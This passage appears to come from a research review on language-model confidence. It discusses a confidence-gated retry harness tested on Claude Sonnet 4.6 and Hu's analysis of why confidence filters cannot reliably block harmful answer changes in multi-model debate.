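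The last column is better evidence that confidence was useful. First answers that the harness accepted were right 77% of the time, compared with 44% for all first answers, while random acceptance did no better than average. Confidence therefore helped identify questions that needed no further work. Retrying confident answers can lower accuracy, which fell from 67% to 64% under the harness in the group with the highest confidence. In the group with the lowest confidence, it rose from 16% to 42%.

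Confidence ratings were little help in choosing between attempts at the same problem. Picking the highest-rated attempt gave 44% accuracy, no better than a single attempt. The ratings varied more than five times as much between problems as between attempts at one problem. Probes were also much better at predicting which problems a model would solve than at predicting which of its solutions was right.

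Cao and colleagues ran the full test only on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the one model of nine whose ratings passed every check of calibration and discrimination, which limits how far the results apply. The harness also always gives an answer, and about 43% of its final answers in the full test were still wrong. They did not test whether abstaining or escalating after the last attempt would have prevented these errors.

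### A filter is only as good as the self-knowledge behind it

Hu's *One Axis, No Brake* examines a limit on such rules in systems where several models discuss a question. A model answers a multiple-choice question, learns that other models disagree, and may change its answer. A developer would like to block harmful changes and allow beneficial ones. A change is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so a filter can identify harmful changes only as well as the available signals, whether stated confidence, word probabilities or activations, distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

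Hu counts every change from a wrong answer as beneficial, although the new answer may also be wrong. This doesn't affect the argument about harmful changes. How strict the limit is depends on how well the signals predict correctness. In Hu's tests of six model families, their AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.89. A filter based on confidence had to block most of the beneficial changes to catch about 95% of the harmful ones.

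A rough calculation shows why, assuming confidence is normally distributed with equal variance for right and wrong answers. A filter that blocks 95% of harmful changes would let through about 13% of beneficial ones at an AUROC of 0.64, 21% at 0.72 and 54% at 0.89. The value of blocking changes also depends on how common each kind is. If most are harmful, even a crude filter can raise accuracy.

Hu also steered activations along a direction associated with correctness. This altered how often the models changed their answers, but within the normal range of steering it affected harmful and beneficial changes about equally. Combining several confidence signals did no better than using the best single one.

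New information can help even when a better filter cannot. Models abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when the other models were unanimously wrong as when their answers were mixed. A developer can therefore reduce harmful changes by avoiding groups of models that make the same mistakes. Hu also recommends external checks and retrieved evidence but did not test them.

A resolver can also supply new information, but only about the items it receives. In the 100-question test, 23% of the first answers that the metacognitive harness accepted were wrong. If the rule had sent doubtful questions to a person instead of back to the model, that person would not have seen these errors.
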